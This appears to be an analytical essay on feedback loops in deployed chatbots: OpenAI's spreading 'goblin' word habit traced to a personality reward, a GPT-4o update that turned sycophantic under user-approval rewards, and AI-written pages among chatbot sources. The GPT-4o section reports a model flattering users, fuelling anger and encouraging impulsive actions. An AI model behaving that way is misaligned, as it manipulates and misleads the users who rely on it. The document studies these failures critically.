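Companies that run chatbots can observe things that experimenters can't, such as how often a word appears in answers read by millions of people. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes the best-documented case of a possible feedback loop in a deployed system. The models behind ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

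### How the creature words spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so "goblin" could have gone from 4 to 11 mentions per thousand answers or per million. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

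A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Creature words were especially common in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which instructed the model to act as a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the average for all other responses.

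The instructions to be playful could explain part of this, so OpenAI also examined the model's reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs for the same task without either word. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but that percentage requires at least 21. If these words had no effect on the reward, a result at least this high in 21 independent datasets would occur about 1.3% of the time.

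The comparison doesn't show that the word itself caused the higher reward, since an output that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too. The habit spreads much the same either way, because training makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely, including the mention of goblins.

OpenAI then tracked the two words during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only to samples with the instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. For example, if the rate under Nerdy rose from 2% to 10%, a rate of 0.025% elsewhere would have risen to about 0.125%. The habit could therefore spread to every kind of conversation and still look specific to one personality.

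### Which steps of the loop OpenAI measured

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps. The evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence in OpenAI's account | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | The company designed a reward for the Nerdy personality | Known from the design |
| 2. Some rewarded outputs contain a creature word | Outputs with these words tended to score higher on the same task | Measured |
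| 3. The words become more common in new outputs | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| 4. Developers fine-tune a model on such outputs | A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" | Presence measured, number and origin not given |
| 5. The model uses the words even more readily | No comparison with a model trained without those examples | Inferred |

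Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit by itself, so the first three steps don't require stored outputs. Those are used only from the fourth step on, where the evidence is weaker. Some of the examples in the fine-tuning data may have been legitimate, such as answers about folklore. When OpenAI searched for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

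The habit could have spread beyond Nerdy in two ways. Reinforcement learning under the Nerdy instructions changes weights that the model also uses for other conversations, so the habit may have transferred. Or the creature words may have entered the fine-tuning data, and a later model learned from that data to use them everywhere. OpenAI thinks the habit first transferred and may then have been reinforced by reuse in the fine-tuning data. Transfer has more direct support, because the rates of creature words with and without the Nerdy instructions rose together during training.

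OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the Nerdy reward from that of reusing the model's outputs. The company could have trained four versions of the same model, with and without the reward, and with and without creature words in the fine-tuning data. If removing the examples with creature words but keeping the reward eliminated the habit outside Nerdy, reuse would be the main cause.

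A later experiment with small open models, reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes both explanations plausible. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that always included the word "goblin" and varied the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, the habit stayed mostly with that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points above the average for other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts, and one model used the word in 60.1% of its answers with the training prompt and 50.5% with other prompts.

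The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained a model on goblin answers without a system prompt, and then on more of them with a specific one, the gap between that prompt and the others averaged 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Part of this reduction is expected, because the first stage had already taught the habit in general. But the same first stage reduced the gap for a different habit, agreeing with users' mistakes, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

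Fine-tuning a model on ordinary conversations that contain creature words could therefore make habits it learns in later personality training spread further. This would be consistent with OpenAI's loop, but the experiment did not test reinforcement learning for this habit. Its training data also had the word in every answer, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a much subtler preference.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

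OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers fell. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Retiring a personality removes its instructions from future prompts but doesn't change what a model has already learned or remove examples from its training data.

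OpenAI removed the training reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this instruction forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

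The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex without removing it from the model. For users who like the goblins, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Some ChatGPT users still noticed goblins in May. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists eight phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common the habit still was.

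Outsiders had trouble reproducing the models' habit of mentioning goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that put short questions to five GPT models and collected ten answers per model and setting. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, and the newer models never did. The post presents such results as evidence against the idea that the habit originated in training on human feedback.

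Ten answers are too few for that conclusion. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The habit may also appear mainly in long or joking conversations. A larger sample from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, suggested the opposite. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words in its traffic, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* records that Arena confirmed the pattern. Arena used no instruction to suppress the words.

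OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained after both changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked. A word filter removes only creatures that someone has already identified, and a reward for playfulness could favour some other image next, so removing the reward is the more important change.

A more general safeguard would limit how far any habit can spread. Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt and penalized the model for changing its answers when it had no system prompt. In the two models they tested, the penalty cut use of the word under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and from 50.5% to 6.1%. Under the training prompt, use of the word rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0% in one model and from 60.1% to 64.0% in the other. Mixing in the original model's answers, which were in effect reference data from before the habit began, worked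 about as well.

### When users' approval changed GPT-4o

User approval can also change a chatbot without an archive of earlier answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, another model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

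The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But OpenAI published no comparison of versions with and without each change, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

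OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results but didn't measure sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures, including thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, applied much the same standard as the new reward. If users overrate flattery in the ratings used to train the model, they will probably overrate it in the test too. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

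In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if users tire of flattery. But if their preferences adapt to the model's outputs, as the theory of adapting evaluators assumes, their long-term satisfaction could rise along with the flattery. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and let behaviour problems block a launch.

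This case is only partly comparable to the goblins. It shows that approval from users can change a model's behaviour in a direction its developers didn't intend, and that existing tests can miss the change. OpenAI says it routinely fine-tunes models on responses written by people or existing models, but it gives no evidence that flattering answers entered such a dataset and made the next model more sycophantic, and its account covers one update rather than several rounds of a loop.

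### AI-written pages among a chatbot's sources

A chatbot with web search can also meet model-written text in the pages it retrieves. Druck and Smith collected the references that ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 and again in early June. They ran an AI detector, GPTZero, on the text of the pages and counted a page as AI-generated if the detector labelled it "AI" or "Mixed":

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
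|---|---|---|
| Comparing named things, such as restaurants | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Asking for advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The overall figure rose by 3.8 percentage points, less than it did for either type of question, probably because pages from advice questions, which are less often AI-generated, made up a larger share of the June sample.

These figures come from one set of questions and don't apply to everything people ask. Most were "which are the best" questions, a popular target for marketers. Druck and Smith give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point for each overall figure, but this covers only the variation between pages, not the detector's errors or the choice of questions.

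Another audit found a much smaller share. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 distinct pages the systems cited, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

In a test on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, the detector Pangram missed 31.4% and GPTZero missed about as many. If Pangram missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages in the audit and flagged no human-written ones, the true AI-generated share would be about 23%, still well below the share in Druck and Smith's data.

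The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Government sites, which rarely rank restaurants or laptops, received a third of the citations to the 25 websites that the four systems cited most often. The two studies also treated mixed texts differently, and Allaham and Diakopoulos combined four chatbots while Druck and Smith examined one. Both results are consistent with a large amount of AI-written text in chatbot sources, but neither percentage applies to chatbots in general.

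Neither percentage measures how much of the cited text the chatbot itself wrote. A detector estimates whether a page was written by AI but doesn't identify the model, and GPTZero's "Mixed" label also covers pages that a person wrote with help from AI. The loop simulated in "RAG Collapse" would require ChatGPT to cite a page based on its own earlier answer to a similar question. For example, if 40% of the references were AI-generated, OpenAI's models wrote half of those, and a tenth of that half repeated such an answer, 2% of all references would belong to the loop.

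The true figure could be higher or lower, and outsiders can't easily measure it. OpenAI might estimate it more accurately by searching the pages ChatGPT cites for passages or lists of recommendations that also appear in its logs of earlier answers. Paraphrased pages would still be hard to trace.

A preference for AI-written pages in general could also increase their influence. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes Kakimov and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For questions about health, money and similar subjects, the summaries cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for search ranking. Druck and Smith found hardly any such difference among the original pages in their simulations, so the preference may depend on the system or the subject.

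### Effects on the people who read the text

A loop can also run through people if they adopt a chatbot's wording or opinions and then write texts that later models learn from. The evidence in this section does not show whether this happens. OpenAI reported what the models wrote and, for GPT-4o, whether users approved, but not whether the users' wording, opinions or ideas changed. Allaham and Diakopoulos warn that AI-written sources could influence public opinion, but they examined the sources, not the readers.

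The writer at TidBITS was at first amused by the goblins, then told ChatGPT in his standing instructions not to mention them. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* told GPT-5.5 that they liked the goblins, which then appeared in every other turn of that conversation. This second case is a small feedback loop in the prompt, since the user's approval of one answer shaped the next ones. Neither anecdote includes information about how the two people wrote afterwards.

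*User First Intelligence* cites research in which people clicked on a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that showed one. Most readers therefore saw the model's wording without opening its sources. This makes it more plausible that the summaries influenced their opinions, but low click rates are not evidence that anyone's opinion changed.

Changes in public writing would be hard to interpret too. If "goblin" became more common online after the launch of GPT-5.1, people might have picked it up from ChatGPT, but they might also have pasted in its answers or been joking about the news. A company could learn more from an A/B test like the one for GPT-4o. It could give two random groups different versions of a model for several weeks, then ask everyone to write something without help and compare the groups' texts.

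Such a test would have to measure variety across the whole group as well as for each person. Suppose ten people working alone each think of three product ideas, and 24 of the 30 are distinct. With a chatbot, each person has four ideas, but only 15 of the 40 are distinct, so the group has fewer ideas to choose from even though each person has produced more.

### What a case can establish without a comparison system

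A single well-documented case can prove that an effect is possible in a real product. It can also narrow down the causes if the company compares outputs within the case, as OpenAI did with outputs for the same task, or with samples produced with and without the Nerdy instructions. Such comparisons are more informative than a rise after a launch, because a launch can also change who uses a product and what they ask.

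OpenAI considered one outside explanation, that "goblin" had become popular on the internet. It argued that a general trend would have affected all of ChatGPT more evenly. This is a good reason to doubt that a trend caused the concentration of mentions in Nerdy, but a trend could have contributed to the third of mentions that occurred elsewhere. Testing the same prompts on a second model that never learned from the Nerdy reward would have given a direct estimate of the reward's effect.

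Published cases also can't show how common such loops are. The word "goblin" was easy to notice because it is rare and funny, yet OpenAI included it in its first check only because one researcher had happened to see it a few times. A similar rise in the use of a word like "important", or a gradual loss of unusual recommendations, could go unnoticed for much longer. A harmless quirk is also less embarrassing for a company to disclose than gradually worsening advice.
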